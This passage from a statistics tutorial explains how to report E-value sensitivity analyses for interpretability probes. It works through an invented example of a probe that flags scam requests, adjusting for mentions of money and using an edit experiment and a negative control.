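2. **Measured nuisance concepts.** List them, because the bound covers only what remains after adjusting for them.
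3. **Overlap.** State whether the target occurs both present and absent at every value of each nuisance concept, and report the smallest cell. Include properties that the data sources fix, such as format.
4. **Bound and scale.** Name the measure and the outcome it counts, and give a value for the confidence limit too. If the outcome is common, which *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* defines as at least 15% of cases, say whether the value comes from the risk ratio or the square root of the odds ratio.
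5. **Benchmark.** Compare the bound with a measured concept. *How to report E-values for meta-analyses* describes a similar proposal in medicine, which compares the E-value with a "reference confounder". A concept with many levels, such as length, needs extra care because its strength depends on the two levels that differ most.
6. **Edit or negative control.** Report what happened, including any side effects of the edit.
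7. **Conclusion at risk.** Name the conclusion that would change, the strength required and the likeliest candidate.

Authors should fill in the first three lines before calculating anything. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* warns that when assumptions stay implicit, researchers test them selectively and get misleading results.

### The form for an invented scam detector

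Suppose a company trains a probe to detect when a user wants help with a scam, then tests it on 1,000 scam requests and 1,000 honest ones. The measured nuisance concept is mentions of money. The table shows the share of requests the probe flags.

| | Mentions money | Doesn't mention money |
|---|---|---|
| Scam requests | 96% of 750 | 72% of 250 |
| Honest requests | 40% of 250 | 4% of 750 |

Overall, the probe flags 90% of the scam requests and 13% of the honest ones, a ratio of 6.9. Half of all the requests mention money, so adjusting for money means giving the two columns equal weight. The shares become (96 + 72)/2 = 84% and (40 + 4)/2 = 22%, and the ratio falls to 3.82. Its E-value is

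3.82 + √(3.82 × 2.82) = 7.1

The lower 95% confidence limit of the ratio is 3.3, which gives an E-value of 6.1.

The benchmark is money, which is three times as common in scam requests as in honest ones (75% against 25%) and multiplies the flags on honest requests by ten (40% against 4%). The bounding factor is 3 × 10/(3 + 10 − 1) = 2.5, so a hidden concept as strong as money would leave a ratio of at least 3.82/2.5 = 1.5. A hidden concept that multiplied flags by ten, as money does, would have to be 3.82 × 9/(10 − 3.82) = 5.6 times as common in scam requests as in honest ones to explain the whole ratio of 3.82.

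However, contractors wrote all the scam requests and real users sent all the honest ones, so the two groups don't overlap in source. The company therefore asks editors to give 200 scam requests an honest purpose and change as little else as possible. The flagged share falls from 90% to 35%. If source made no difference, this share should match that of honest requests that mention money equally often, which is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 4% = 31%. The 4-point gap is about one standard error, so the contractors' style seems to matter little.

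| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The score measures whether a request is for a scam |
| Measured nuisance concepts | Mentions of money |
| Overlap | Money: yes, smallest cell 250. Source: none |
| Bound and scale | E-value for being flagged, adjusted for money: 7.1 (6.1 at the confidence limit) |
| Benchmark | A concept as strong as money leaves a ratio of at least 1.5 |
| Edit | Honest purpose, same source: flags fall from 90% to 35%, but words such as "trick" often disappear too |
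| Negative control | Accuracy 88.5%; best of 20 random networks 74%; p = 1/21 = 0.048 |
| Conclusion at risk | That the probe detects the purpose of a request; deceptive vocabulary could explain the result if it multiplies flags by ten and is 5.6 times as common in scam requests |

Words such as "trick" and "fake" could easily be 5.6 times as common in scam requests as in honest ones, so an E-value of 7.1 reported by itself could make the finding look more secure than it is. The company should next test the probe on honest requests that contain those words, such as a question about how to spot a fake invoice. It also shouldn't treat a flag as proof of a scam, because the probe flags 40% of honest requests that mention money.
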